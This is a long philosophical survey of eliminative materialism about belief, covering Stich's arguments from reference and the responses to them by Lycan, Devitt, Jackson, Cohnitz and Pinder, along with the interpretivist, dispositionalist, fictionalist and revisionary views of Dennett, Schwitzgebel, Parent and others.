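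Belief could be such a case. Suppose it is unsettled whether beliefs must have the causal structure that connectionists say is missing from the brain. Papineau doubts that the connectionists are right, but if they are, people might have states that lack this structure but meet every undisputed condition for being beliefs. There would then be no fact about whether those states are beliefs. On Papineau's account, though, eliminativists would be right if nothing in people met even the undisputed conditions. Stich's 1991 argument made such a clear victory very hard to achieve.

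Scientists can close such a gap by tightening the definition, but Papineau doubts that anything makes one way of doing so correct. He compares caloric and electricity. Scientists once thought both were fluids that flow between bodies, and later learned that neither is, yet they now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. Papineau suspects that the difference comes from scientific politics, because people who want to be seen as continuing a tradition keep its words, while people who want to break with it announce that the things it posited never existed.

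The two cases may be less alike than Papineau suggests. Supporters of the caloric theory held that caloric cannot be created or destroyed, but rubbing two objects together can produce heat indefinitely. Electric charge, by contrast, is conserved, and charged particles do move along a wire. Scientists had better reasons for keeping electricity than he allows, though they had no rule for how much of the old theory had to survive.

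Ordinary belief reports can remain useful while scientists decide how to handle a gap in a definition. Lycan compares "believe" with "solid". Physicists discovered that a granite boulder is mostly empty space, so in one sense it isn't solid, but it is still hard and has no gaps anyone can see or feel. He suggests that scientists might similarly force us to distinguish an undemanding sense of "believe" from a more demanding one, though he thinks no eliminativist has yet given a good reason to do so.

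### Venus and the big bang

Stich had another argument in the same paper, meant to apply even if "belief" definitely refers to nothing. The causal chains that connect his use of "Rebecca" with his daughter, "water" with water, and "quark" with quarks are quite different from one another. He thought they had little in common except that people intuitively count them all as reference. We could define many other relations between words and things by choosing a slightly different collection of chains. He called one of them REFERENCE*, and said that "believes that *p*" may well REFER* to many people even if it refers to no one. If reference is special only because we happen to favour it intuitively, he couldn't see why anyone should care whether "believes that *p*" refers.

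The problem is that nothing in this argument is specific to belief. Jackson (2009), in *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, agreed that if the truth of eliminativism depends on which theory of reference is correct, and no theory is uniquely correct, then there is no uniquely correct answer about eliminativism. But Stich quotes him as adding that an argument that works for the propositional attitudes will also work for the big bang, cures for AIDS, and Venus.

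Astronomers have landed spacecraft on Venus, and whether it exists doesn't seem to depend on how we decide to use the word "refer". But the same reasoning, applied to Venus, would make its existence depend on that. Venus would exist only if "Venus" refers to something, and many relations might count as reference. "Venus" stands in some of them to the planet and in others to nothing. If none of these relations is the right one, there would be no fact about whether Venus exists. If one of them is right only because our intuitions favour it, there would be a fact, but it would hardly be worth knowing.

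Stich could have answered part of this. His claim about indeterminacy applied only to words from seriously mistaken theories, and our theory of Venus is a good one. The planet fits astronomers' description of it, and the history of the name leads back to it, so "Venus" refers to the planet on both of the main theories of reference. This reply is less secure for the big bang, since cosmologists may yet greatly revise their account of the early universe. Even so, it would be strange if what happened billions of years ago depended on which theory of reference best suits a discarded cosmological theory.

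This answer doesn't help with the argument from REFERENCE*, which applies to good theories as much as to bad ones. Jackson had pressed Stich on this point years before the 2009 chapter. Papineau reports that in a 1993 reply to Jackson, Stich withdrew the claim that reference is unimportant, because it would have implied that every claim about the world is unimportant too. Jackson still thought that questions about what exists depend on reference, and he looked for a way to identify the relation that matters for them. Stich eventually denied that these questions depend on reference at all.

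## Stich's break with arguments from reference

In 1991 Stich still assumed that whether beliefs exist depends on what the word "belief" refers to. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) he gave up this assumption, and with it his own argument for eliminativism. He and Michael Bishop explained the reason more simply in *The Flight to Reference* (1998). They argue that eliminativists have not shown how a theory of reference could let them conclude that there are no beliefs from the falsity of folk psychology. They think Lycan's argument that beliefs exist fails at the same point.

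### What a theory of reference is for

When Stich asked what makes a theory of reference correct, he found that philosophers working on such theories had hardly discussed the question. He could think of two things they might be trying to do.

One is the task he had suggested in 1991, describing people's tacit theory of reference, which he calls "folk semantics". If this is what philosophers are doing, it explains why they spend so much time on imaginary cases, such as Kripke's story about Gödel or Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks like water but isn't H₂O. Devitt agreed with Stich that most philosophers in the field are doing this, but thought they should be doing something else.

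But the tacit theory itself may be false. Psychologists have found, for example, that many people expect a ball to keep curving after it leaves a curved tube. The psychologists describe this expectation correctly, but the expectation is wrong, because the ball goes straight. If folk semantics is like folk physics, people could be just as wrong about what their words refer to, and we would need some science to correct them.

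On Chomsky's account of grammar, a string of words is grammatical in a dialect because the speakers' tacit grammar allows it, so the tacit grammar can't be wrong about which strings are grammatical. Stich gives the example of a game he calls "Stich-chess", which has an extra rule that a player is in checkmate if a capture leaves him with only three pieces. The inventor can't be mistaken about whether this counts as checkmate in Stich-chess, because his rule makes it so. If folk semantics works the same way, a word refers to whatever the tacit theory implies it refers to.

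Stich once tried to find out what the tacit theory contains. As Cohnitz recounts in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?* (2007), he told people what Democritus had said about atoms, or Mendel about genes, and what modern scientists say about them. He asked whether Democritus or Mendel was referring to the same things as the scientists. He gave up after about a hundred responses, because people agreed so little that he couldn't find any principle behind their answers. This was only an informal pilot study, but it fits his 1991 claim that people have no settled view about words from mistaken theories.

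Alternatively, philosophers might be trying to describe a relation between words and things that some science uses. No science has a ready-made theory of reference, but linguists, anthropologists and historians may rely on such a relation in their explanations. For example, a historian of chemistry may need to say what Priestley was talking about, and a philosopher could work out what relation her explanation requires. In 1996 Stich doubted that any of these fields used such a relation to explain anything. By 2009 Devitt had persuaded him that this was less clear for linguistics. But linguists and historians might use different relations, and a philosopher who wanted to know whether "belief" refers to anything would then have to choose between them.

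### The missing step

Even if philosophers could agree on one of these jobs and finish it, Bishop and Stich think a gap would remain. They set out the eliminativist's argument in roughly these steps:

1. "Belief" is a theoretical term of folk psychology.
2. Folk psychology is radically false.
3. A theoretical term refers to whatever has most of the properties its theory specifies, so the central terms of radically false theories refer to nothing.
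4. So "belief" refers to nothing.
5. Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it.
6. So there are no beliefs.

Line 4 is about a word and line 6 is about what exists, so the argument needs line 5 to connect them. Stich calls line 5 a disquotation principle, because the word has quotation marks on one side of the principle and not on the other. Even if Lycan's causal-historical theory shows that "belief" refers to some inner state, he too needs line 5 to conclude that such states are beliefs.

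In lines 3 and 4, "refers" stands for one particular relation, which links a word to whatever has most of the properties its theory specifies. Line 5 might not hold for that relation, even though it seems too obvious to need defending and Bishop and Stich agree that it must hold for any relation that deserves the name "reference".

Such a principle fails for many relations between words and things. One relation, for example, links each English word to the things people used it for a thousand years ago. "Meat" meant food in general then, so this relation links "meat" to bread, although bread isn't meat. The description theorist's relation is a much better candidate for reference than this one, but she still has to show that it obeys the principle.

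Bishop and Stich argue that a philosopher who argues from reference faces a dilemma. If she says that nothing counts as reference unless it obeys line 5, then she can't call her relation "reference" until she has shown that it does. If she says that her relation is reference whether or not it obeys line 5, then line 5 is a substantial claim that she has to argue for. The relations favoured by description theorists and causal-historical theorists link some words to different things, so at most one of them can obey line 5 in every case, and perhaps neither does. Bishop and Stich don't claim to have shown that the missing argument can't be given, but they say that as far as they know nobody has tried to give it, and that they have no idea how to begin.

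Bishop and Stich find the same gap in an argument of Philip Kitcher's about the history of science. Critics of scientific realism point out that many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, and conclude that ours are probably false too. Kitcher replied that past scientists often said true things in misleading words. Priestley used "dephlogisticated air" to mean air from which phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, had been removed. But sometimes he used the phrase for the gas that he and his mice had just been breathing, which was oxygen. Kitcher held that the phrase then referred to oxygen, so Priestley was right to say that dephlogisticated air supports combustion better than ordinary air. Bishop and Stich object that Kitcher needs a principle linking reference to truth, and that he hasn't shown that the reference relation he describes satisfies it.

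Kitcher suggested in reply that scientists also posit something to explain what they observe and then draw further conclusions from it. The astronomers who posited Neptune, for instance, then calculated where it would be. Bishop and Stich answered that the astronomers could rely on Newtonian physics, which was extremely well confirmed. Nobody has a well-confirmed theory implying that Kitcher's relation, or the eliminativist's, obeys the required principle.

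Line 5 needs no further argument on a deflationary account of reference, such as those of Hartry Field and Paul Horwich. On these accounts, there is no complex relation between words and things for a theory to describe. "Belief" refers to something if and only if that thing is a belief, and there is nothing more to say about what it refers to. The same holds for every other word. But deflationists can't use line 5 to settle whether beliefs exist, because to establish line 4 they would first have to show that there are no beliefs, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

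### Cohnitz's defence of the principle

Cohnitz thinks the argument is complete. If a description theory is true of our words, he says, it is also true of the word "beliefs" when we say that beliefs exist. We are then saying that something fits the description we associate with "belief", which is also what the theory requires for "belief" to refer to something. So beliefs exist if and only if "belief" refers to them. The same reasoning works for a causal-historical theory. The principle seems to fail only if we apply one theory to the word inside the quotation marks and another to the word outside them.

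A theory of reference could violate the principle. Cohnitz's example is a theory on which "Pegasus" refers to a horse that doesn't exist. But neither Lycan nor the eliminativists rely on such a theory.

I think Cohnitz is right that line 5 is no extra burden for someone who has already shown that her theory is true of our words. The difficulty is then with line 3, because she has to show that the relation she describes determines what our words are about. If her evidence is that the theory fits people's judgments about Gödel and Twin Earth, she must assume that these judgments are a good guide to reference, which again raises Stich's question about what a theory of reference is for.

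Cohnitz suggested that we could also come to trust a theory of reference because it gives the right answers in cases where we already know what exists. Bishop objected that if we can settle those cases without a theory of reference, we must have another way to find out what exists, and it is unclear why a theory of reference should do better in the hard cases. Cohnitz replied that our other methods fail in the hard cases. Easy cases can rule out some theories, as phlogiston counts against an unrestricted causal theory. But a causal theorist can add a restriction that deals with phlogiston, and the easy cases may not settle whether "belief" meets that restriction.

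### Gödel in New Jersey and Hong Kong

If theories of reference depend on people's judgments, it matters whether people make the same judgments. In 2004 Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stich reported an experiment that tested whether these judgments differ across cultures. Earlier psychological research had suggested that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. The four therefore predicted that East Asians would be more likely to make judgments that fit a description theory, and Westerners to make judgments that fit a causal-historical theory.

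They tested 31 Western students at Rutgers University in New Jersey and 41 English-speaking Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. Each student read four stories. Two were modelled on Kripke's Gödel case, where the description that a speaker associates with a name fits someone other than the name's original bearer. The other two were modelled on the case of Jonah, where the description fits nobody. Perhaps no prophet was ever swallowed by a whale, but the Bible story could still be a legend about a real man. The students had to say whom a speaker who used the name was talking about. They scored one point for each answer that agreed with the causal-historical theory, so they could score up to two points for each pair of stories. Cohnitz gives the average scores:

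| Stories | Rutgers students | Hong Kong students |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel cases | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Jonah cases | 1.23 | 1.32 |

In the Gödel cases, the Rutgers students gave the causal-historical answer a little more than half the time and the Hong Kong students a little less than a third of the time, a statistically significant difference. In the Jonah cases, the Hong Kong students gave it slightly more often, contrary to the prediction, but the difference was not significant.

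Students in the same place also disagreed. In a later paper, the same four researchers reported that up to 45 per cent of Americans gave the descriptivist answer to a story, and that over 30 per cent of Chinese participants sometimes gave the causal-historical one.

Critics questioned what the experiment had measured. Genoveva Martí argued that it tested people's opinions about reference rather than how they use names. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood pointed out that the question was ambiguous, since students could answer from the speaker's point of view or from that of the narrator, who knows who wrote the proof. Sytsma, Livengood and two colleagues later removed the ambiguity in a study that included Japanese participants, and still found a difference between cultures. Pinder (2016), in *Folk Semantic Intuitions, Arguments from Reference and Eliminative Materialism*, judges from the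 follow-up experiments that the evidence for variation is "reasonably robust", but notes that philosophers still disagree about what it implies for their methods.

### The general attack

In *Against Arguments from Reference* (2009), Mallon, Machery, Nichols and Stich used these findings against every argument that draws a philosophical conclusion from a theory of reference, including arguments about race and moral knowledge. Philosophers had tested their theories of reference against their own judgments and those of a few colleagues. The four researchers thought that if other people judge differently, philosophers can respond in three ways, none of which saves these arguments.

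One way is to become a deflationist, but a deflationist can't use reference to settle what exists. Another is to look for evidence other than judgments about cases, though the researchers saw no good candidates. Someone might choose a causal-historical theory because it allows beliefs to exist even if folk psychology is false, but then she can't use the theory to argue that beliefs exist.

The remaining option is to accept that different theories of reference are true of different groups. If a description theory is true of one group's words and a causal-historical theory is true of another's, and folk psychology is false, then the first group could truly say "There are no beliefs" while the second truly said "There are beliefs", without contradicting each other. Since judgments vary even among people with the same background, two philosophers from the same department could argue for years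 without knowing whether they disagreed, which the researchers found absurd.

Cohnitz objects that the 2004 experiment has little to do with arguments about belief. It tested proper names, while "belief" is a general term from a supposed theory. The eliminativist also thinks nothing fits the description associated with "belief", which makes it more like "Jonah" than "Gödel". The experiment found no significant difference in the Jonah cases. This objection seems right to me. Stich's pilot study asked about more suitable words, such as "atom" and "gene", but it was too informal to settle much. Cohnitz also accuses Stich and his colleagues of misunderstanding what a theory of reference is supposed to explain. He says philosophers developed these theories to explain how reference works, not to decide what exists, and he doubts anyone ever made the bad arguments that Stich attacks.

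### Devitt's paradigm cases

Devitt thought Stich had made the task of a theory of reference seem more mysterious than it is. The task is to find out what reference is, and we can begin as we would with anything else. First we collect clear examples, such as the relation between the name "Jemima" and Jemima, and clear non-examples, such as the relation between "Jemima" and a dog called Fido. Ordinary people are as good as anyone at picking these out. Then we look for what the examples share and the non-examples lack. This may show that some of our first judgments were wrong, as people were wrong to think that whales are fish. Finally, we show that the relation we have found is useful to science.

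Stich called Devitt's proposal sensible and "initially quite appealing", but thought it would leave the important questions open. The relation between "Jemima" and Jemima fits both a description theory and a causal-historical one, so we can't use simple examples to choose between them. We need cases like Gödel's, which people in different cultures may judge differently. Devitt would then need a principled reason to count one group's judgments and ignore another's. Stich admitted that this objection rested on a single study and that much research remained to be done.

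He had another objection that doesn't depend on experiments. Devitt had long defended causal-historical theories of many words, but he expected description theories to be right about others, such as "bachelor". Reference might therefore turn out to be two relations, as jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. That isn't a problem for jade, because a mineralogist can test whether a disputed stone is either of these. But "phlogiston" refers to something on some causal theories and to nothing on a description theory, and we can't work out from the clear examples which kind of reference it has. The same would be true of "belief" if folk psychology were radically false.

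Despite these disagreements, Devitt also rejected arguments that use a theory of reference to decide what exists.

### Jackson's criterion

Jackson wanted to keep such arguments. He accepted that we might call several relations "reference", as long as one of them is the right one for questions about what exists. People use language to communicate the content of their thoughts about how things are, and to do this they need shared conventions that link words to the things they are thinking about. Jackson proposed that the right reference relation is the one that lets these conventions communicate that content.

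Stich replied that he could go through the eliminativist's argument without saying or writing a word. He could suppose that beliefs are posits of folk psychology and that folk psychology is seriously mistaken, and wonder whether it follows that there are no beliefs. An account of how written or spoken words refer wouldn't help him, because he wouldn't have produced any. Someone might answer that he would be thinking in English, so an account of English words would also apply to his thoughts. Stich was inclined to agree that he would be thinking in English. But Jackson can't give this answer, because he explains what words refer to by what people are thinking about. Jackson would need a separate account of what determines the content of thoughts, and his criterion doesn't provide one.

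Jackson's proposal also faces a more direct problem in this debate. The thoughts he starts from are mostly beliefs, so an eliminativist would have to accept that there are beliefs before she could use his criterion to find out whether "belief" refers to anything.

### Pinder and the example of Pluto

Pinder defends Churchland's argument without claiming to know how ordinary words refer. He uses Rudolf Carnap's idea of explication, in which a theorist replaces a vague everyday concept with a more precise one. In 2006, for example, the International Astronomical Union excluded Pluto by defining a planet as a body that orbits a star, is large enough for gravity to make it round but too small for fusion, and has cleared its orbit of debris. A survey of what ordinary speakers meant by "planet" could not have proved the astronomers wrong, because they were not trying to report that meaning. Carnap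 thought a good explication should be precise, reasonably similar to the old concept, and fruitful in research.

Pinder suggests reading Churchland as proposing an explication of "belief". For scientific purposes, a state counts as a belief only if it comes close enough to obeying the laws of folk psychology. Pinder argues that this explication is precise, and that it is similar to the ordinary concept because people use the laws to explain and predict behaviour. He counts it as fruitful because it supports Churchland's answer to the problem of other minds. If nothing comes close enough to obeying the laws, there are no beliefs in this sense, regardless of how students in New Jersey or Hong Kong judge the Gödel case. Pinder (2017) uses the same defence for Robin Andreasen's argument that race is biologically real.

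This also avoids the problem that Bishop and Stich raised. Once we stipulate what counts as a belief, we can ask directly whether anything in people meets that condition, so the argument no longer needs a premise about reference.

The obvious objection is that people wanted to know whether there are beliefs in the ordinary sense. Pinder answers that ordinary concepts are too imprecise for serious theories of the mind, just as the ordinary idea of infinity is no use to mathematicians. Even if he is right, scientists can make a concept precise in more than one way. They could define a belief as any inner state that carries information and helps to guide action, and then there might be beliefs even if most of the folk laws were false. Pinder accepts that if such an explication turned out to be better than Churchland's, we should conclude that there are beliefs. He thinks Churchland could reply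 that any such concept would be either too unlike the ordinary one or useless for explaining behaviour. But psychologists already explain a good deal in terms of beliefs, so Churchland would have to show that their explanations don't really depend on the concept.

### What decides whether beliefs exist

Stich withdrew an argument for eliminativism without concluding that folk psychology is true. In 2009 he still wrote that "the jury is still out" on that question.

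Some philosophers had worried for a different reason that there might be no beliefs. They feared this would follow if nobody could "naturalize" the mind, which means explaining in scientific terms how a brain state can have content. In *Deconstructing the Mind*, Stich called this worry deeply confused. He argued that, on any plausible account of what naturalizing requires, failing to do it would not show that there are no beliefs.

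Stich argued that even if the sciences develop as eliminativists predict, their findings won't decide whether beliefs exist. People will decide through a pragmatic process in which social and political considerations play a large part. Suppose that neuroscientists discover something like Churchland's "solids" and use them to explain what people do. Lawyers have to ask what a defendant believed, so they would have reason to keep the word "belief" and apply it to the solids. Researchers who wanted to present their work as revolutionary would have reason to announce that there are no beliefs. Papineau had made a similar suggestion about why scientists kept electricity and dropped caloric.

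Stich's proposal that politics could have a part in deciding what exists is plausible if everyone agrees about what goes on in people's brains but disagrees about whether to call any of it belief. It is hard to see what further discovery could settle that dispute. A social process could not change what goes on in the brain, just as the 2006 decision about Pluto changed only what astronomers call it. The proposal is less plausible if the findings are one-sided. If people turned out to be like Egan's remote-controlled robot, with nothing inside them that produced their behaviour, there would be little to negotiate.

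By 2009 Stich was also inclined to agree with Field and Horwich that the search for the nature of reference is misguided. If they are right, there is no special relation for Devitt's examples or Jackson's criterion to pick out, and people's judgments about Gödel must reflect something else. Asking whether "belief" refers to anything would then just be another way of asking whether there are beliefs.

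## Positions between elimination and vindication

Many philosophers agree with the Churchlands that neuroscientists probably won't find separate beliefs in the brain, but still think people are right to talk about beliefs. They give different reasons, which are easiest to compare by looking at a hard case.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of Juliet, a white academic who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised by excellent essays when black students write them, and the thought of her daughter dating a black man upsets her. According to folk psychology as Stich described it in 1983, a single stock of beliefs guides both what people sincerely say and what they do. An eliminativist could use Juliet as evidence that there is no such stock.

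| Position | What it says about belief | What its defenders reject |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretivism | A system has beliefs if attributing them predicts and makes sense of its behaviour well enough | That folk psychology is seriously mistaken |
| Dispositionalism | Believing something is being disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of people who believe it | That folk psychology is seriously mistaken |
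| Mental fictionalism, in its eliminativist form | There are no beliefs, but talk of them is a useful story | Only the further claim that people should stop talking about beliefs |
| Revision of categories | Some everyday categories are unsuitable for science | That nothing belongs to a category if science has no use for it |

### Patterns in behaviour

Dennett's interpretivism starts from how we predict behaviour. We could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits or its program, but it is usually easier to assume that the computer wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that, for Dennett, any object is an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally.

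Dennett thinks that beliefs are abstractions worth taking seriously, because they help us describe a real pattern. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares them to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points and not pieces of matter, but which physicists use to describe real forces. "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is just as well defined, but nobody has any use for it. Dennett once called his view "instrumentalism", which suggests that beliefs are only a convenience. Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, reports that Dennett came to regard the word as "a tactical error", because he had always been a sort of realist.

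Dennett explains what makes a pattern real with pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. A program prints each row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produces five black bars with some random errors. Giving the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, giving the rule and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. He says that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

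Information theory shows how errors weaken a pattern. If a fraction *q* of the dots are wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about

900 × [−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)] bits,

plus a little for the rule. This is about 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong and 730 bits if 25 per cent are. If half are wrong, it is 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing and no pattern remains.

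Folk psychology saves far more effort than this. If you throw a brick at someone, you don't need to trace the light to her eyes and the signals through her nerves to predict that she will duck. Some of these predictions fail, and Dennett treats the failures as noise.

Fodor thought that the pattern must come from an orderly process in the brain that other processes partly obscure, as when a program prints perfect bars and then adds errors. Dennett made a second set of pictures to show that the pattern could arise in another way. He began with blurred clusters of dots, then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots at random and gave all three the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars gradually appeared, although no step printed a bar. Dennett agrees with Churchland that beliefs may similarly look more definite than the underlying brain states because people express them in separate words.

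Churchland concludes that folk psychology is probably false, but Dennett thinks it describes a pattern in people's behaviour that exists whatever the brain is like. He accepts that neuroscientists could find a better pattern. They could certainly predict some behaviour that folk psychology treats as noise, but their description might be too long for anyone to use. Dennett therefore calls Churchland's expectation that people will abandon folk psychology a hunch.

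False theories can also describe real patterns, as Ptolemy's astronomy did, and this weakens Dennett's defence. Folk psychology would be wrong in the same way if it described real patterns but made false claims about what goes on inside people. Dennett therefore needs something like Egan's view that folk psychology does not specify how the brain is organized.

Dennett can still hold that beliefs have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and we predict the difference by considering what passers-by will come to believe. Dennett counts a predictive difference of this kind as a causal one. But if two beliefs fit the pattern in Inspector Clouseau's behaviour equally well, Dennett's account doesn't clearly provide a fact about which one Clouseau used.

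Dennett accepts that in some cases there may be no fact about which of two interpretations gives a person's true beliefs. He imagines Brown and Jones interpreting a woman, Ella, slightly differently. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones may do better on other occasions, and both may predict her well in the long run. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the disagreement can be deeper than a difference of scale, because both interpreters may have found real patterns, and nothing further settles which one is right about Ella's beliefs.

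Suppose Brown says that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent, and Brown treats her reactions to students as noise. Jones says that she doesn't believe it and that her articles express only what she would like to believe. If they predict her behavior equally well, Dennett can say that neither interpretation is the only correct one. But an interpreter who expects her arguments and her unguarded reactions to follow different patterns will probably predict her behavior better than either. This more complicated pattern is also real by Dennett's definition, but the definition doesn't settle whether Juliet has the belief.

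### In-between believing

Schwitzgebel thinks that some questions about belief have no yes-or-no answer. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he treats believing something as having a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge will normally look there when she wants some, feel surprised if it has gone, and conclude that she needn't buy any. These are dispositions to act, feel and think, whereas earlier behaviourists concentrated on dispositions to act.

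Schwitzgebel (2013), in *A dispositional approach to attitudes*, gives a more exact definition. To have an attitude is mainly to have dispositions that match its stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. The stereotype usually comes from folk psychology and consists of what ordinary people regard as characteristic of the attitude. Some attitudes have further conditions.

A person whose dispositions only partly match those typical of a belief can be somewhere between having the belief and lacking it. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, gives the example of Juliet, who has some of the dispositions typical of someone who believes that the races are equally intelligent, but lacks others. He holds that it isn't quite right to say either that she has the belief or that she lacks it, and that once we have described what she says, does and feels,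 there is no further fact about whether she believes it.

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel presents his account as an explication in Carnap's sense, the method Pinder used to defend Churchland. If a belief must closely fit Churchland's laws, there may be no beliefs, but if it only has to match Schwitzgebel's stereotypes well enough, there are many.

Some philosophers do think there is a definite answer about Juliet. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne rejects intellectualism and describes its supporters as giving priority to the connection between belief and what people say or consciously judge. They hold that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent but fails to live up to her belief. One argument for their view is that beliefs are intelligent states, and only the processes involved in language and conscious thought are sophisticated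 enough to produce them.

Schwitzgebel rejects it too. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he argues, partly on ethical grounds, that really believing something requires acting accordingly. He thinks this use of the word "belief" better expresses our values and encourages people to examine how they live as well as what they say. An eliminativist may object that our values don't determine what is in people's heads. But if philosophers agree about Juliet's dispositions and disagree only about what to call them, practical reasons could settle the matter, as Stich suggested in 1996.

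People usually assume that they can predict from a belief report both what someone will say and how she will behave. In *Two roles for belief attribution* (2017), a blog post, Schwitzgebel writes that when a simplifying assumption behind our reports fails, we have to change some of the ways we attribute belief. One reader replied that it would be strange for someone in a single, half-formed state to defend a view vehemently while acting against it, and suggested that there might be two different dispositional states.

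A similar complaint comes from philosophers who think that beliefs are inner representations. Moore and Botterill (2023) reject Schwitzgebel's account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. They note that Schwitzgebel himself calls his approach "superficial", because it identifies belief with a pattern in what people do and experience, while "deep" accounts identify belief with whatever causes the pattern. A defender of a deep account could say that Juliet has two conflicting representations, one she uses in arguments and another that affects her reactions to students. This would explain her behaviour, whereas Schwitzgebel's account mainly describes it. But a deep account needs evidence that people have such representations, and eliminativists doubt that they do.

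### Belief as a useful story

Mental fictionalists hold that talk about the mind is best treated as a kind of storytelling. Some deny that beliefs exist, and others are agnostic. Some claim that people are already telling a story when they talk about beliefs, while others only recommend that we treat such talk as a story. In *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, Parent (2024) recommends fictionalism to people who deny that beliefs exist, though he is more agnostic.

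He starts from the sentence "Santa Claus wears a red suit". We can accept it without supposing that Santa exists if we take it to mean that, according to common folklore, Santa wears a red suit. Parent's basic rule treats belief reports similarly:

A sentence "*p*" that uses the vocabulary of folk psychology is true if and only if, according to folk psychology, *p*.

By this rule, "Some actions are caused by beliefs and desires" is true even if there are no beliefs or desires. Parent applies the rule only where talk of beliefs and desires is practically indispensable. Elsewhere the words keep their usual meaning, so an eliminativist can still say "There are no beliefs" and mean it literally.

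Common folklore doesn't include the beliefs of particular people. Parent answers that it can include generalizations, such as that the winner of a contest believes that she won, other things being equal. Together with facts about who won, these generalizations imply claims about individuals. The story may still have gaps. If Miley keeps smoking, for example, folk psychology may not settle whether she wants to quit but can't, or could quit but doesn't really want to. Parent says that fictionalists can accept such a gap or fill it by adding to the story.

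They could do either with Juliet, but they need to be careful about which generalizations they add. One might imply that she has the belief because she sincerely asserts it, and another that she lacks it because of how she treats people. Parent prefers to count a claim as true in the story if we can formally derive it from the story's sentences. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so a story that implied both claims would also imply that Juliet believes the moon is made of cheese. Qualifying the generalizations with phrases such as "other things being equal" can prevent this, but someone then has to work out when other things are equal.

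The rule also helps eliminativists respond to Boghossian's challenge. They want to say that neuroscience describes what exists, but they can't explain this in terms of robust truth. Parent suggests that they assert sentences about neurons outright and accept sentences about beliefs only as part of the story. They can then distinguish what they think exists from what is merely useful to talk about.

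Fictionalists still have to explain why folk psychology is so useful for predicting what people do, when other fictions, such as stories about Santa Claus, predict little. The most likely explanation is Dennett's, that folk psychology tracks a real pattern in people's behaviour. A fictionalist who accepts this disagrees with him mainly about whether the pattern is enough for beliefs to exist. Dennett notes a similar disagreement about centres of gravity, which Peter Smith treated as useful fictions and Dretske as real.

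### Sorting the brain differently

Neuroscientists usually investigate a mental function by scanning people while they perform a task that requires it, such as reading. Ideally, each function would correspond to one structure in the brain and each structure to one function. Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, describes how often this fails and what researchers have proposed instead:

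- Price and Friston (2005) considered a region that is active when people read words, when they classify animals by how they look, and when they process sights and touches more generally. They proposed giving it a single function, "sensorimotor integration".
- Lenartowicz and colleagues (2010) compared brain activity across studies of five supposed functions. Response selection stood apart, but they couldn't clearly distinguish working memory, response inhibition and cognitive control from one another. The results for task switching were unclear, so the five functions might really be two or three.
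- Michael Anderson proposed describing each region by how much it contributes to many different tasks, without assigning it a function of its own.

Categories like these look nothing like those of folk psychology, but Dewhurst thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that the folk categories are empty. In his view, folk psychology describes the behaviour of whole people, while neuroscientists study the mechanisms that produce it. To say that someone believes something is to say that she is likely to act as though it were true. Scientists may therefore need to drop an everyday concept when they study the brain, while everyone else goes on using it. Dewhurst calls this a kind of partial eliminativism. Francken and Slors had proposed something similar.

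The evidence Dewhurst describes has rather little to do with the debate about belief. The studies concern functions such as reading and response inhibition, and none tests whether belief corresponds to anything in the brain. He also claims that no discovery in cognitive science could refute what we say when we attribute a belief, which seems too strong. If someone turned out to be like Egan's remote-controlled robot, most people would probably stop saying that she had beliefs of her own, however she behaved.

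Other proposals concern one concept at a time. Besides Griffiths on emotion and Machery on concepts, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Valerie Hardcastle, who argues that the neural basis of pain is too complex for any one thing to match the everyday idea. A psychologist could treat belief the same way, by using one category for Juliet's considered judgments and another for her unguarded reactions. She might have states of both kinds even though "belief" is too crude a label for either. According to the encyclopedia, if psychologists dropped every category that covers many different things, they would have to give up memory and inference too.

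### Ramsey and Tümkaya on what eliminativism is

William Ramsey, who worked with Stich on connectionism, argued in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't* (2021) that such proposals are not forms of eliminativism, because they only dissolve a category. An eliminativist claims that something people thought existed does not, whereas someone who splits emotion into several kinds doesn't deny that people get angry. Ramsey finds it ironic that philosophers who object to putting different things under one label do so themselves when they call their view "eliminativism".

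Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, replies that Ramsey has misunderstood the tradition. On his reading, Quine, Feyerabend, Rorty and Stich were mainly proposing a method, in which scientists try a rival theory when it looks likely to do better than folk psychology, and revise, replace or abandon the old categories as needed. Conclusions about what exists come afterwards and depend on how the science turns out. Quine and Rorty knew the difference between reducing something and eliminating it, but they didn't think it mattered much. The Churchlands, too, sometimes preferred the name "revisionary materialism". Tümkaya therefore regards the work of Griffiths, Machery and Hardcastle as a continuation of eliminativism.

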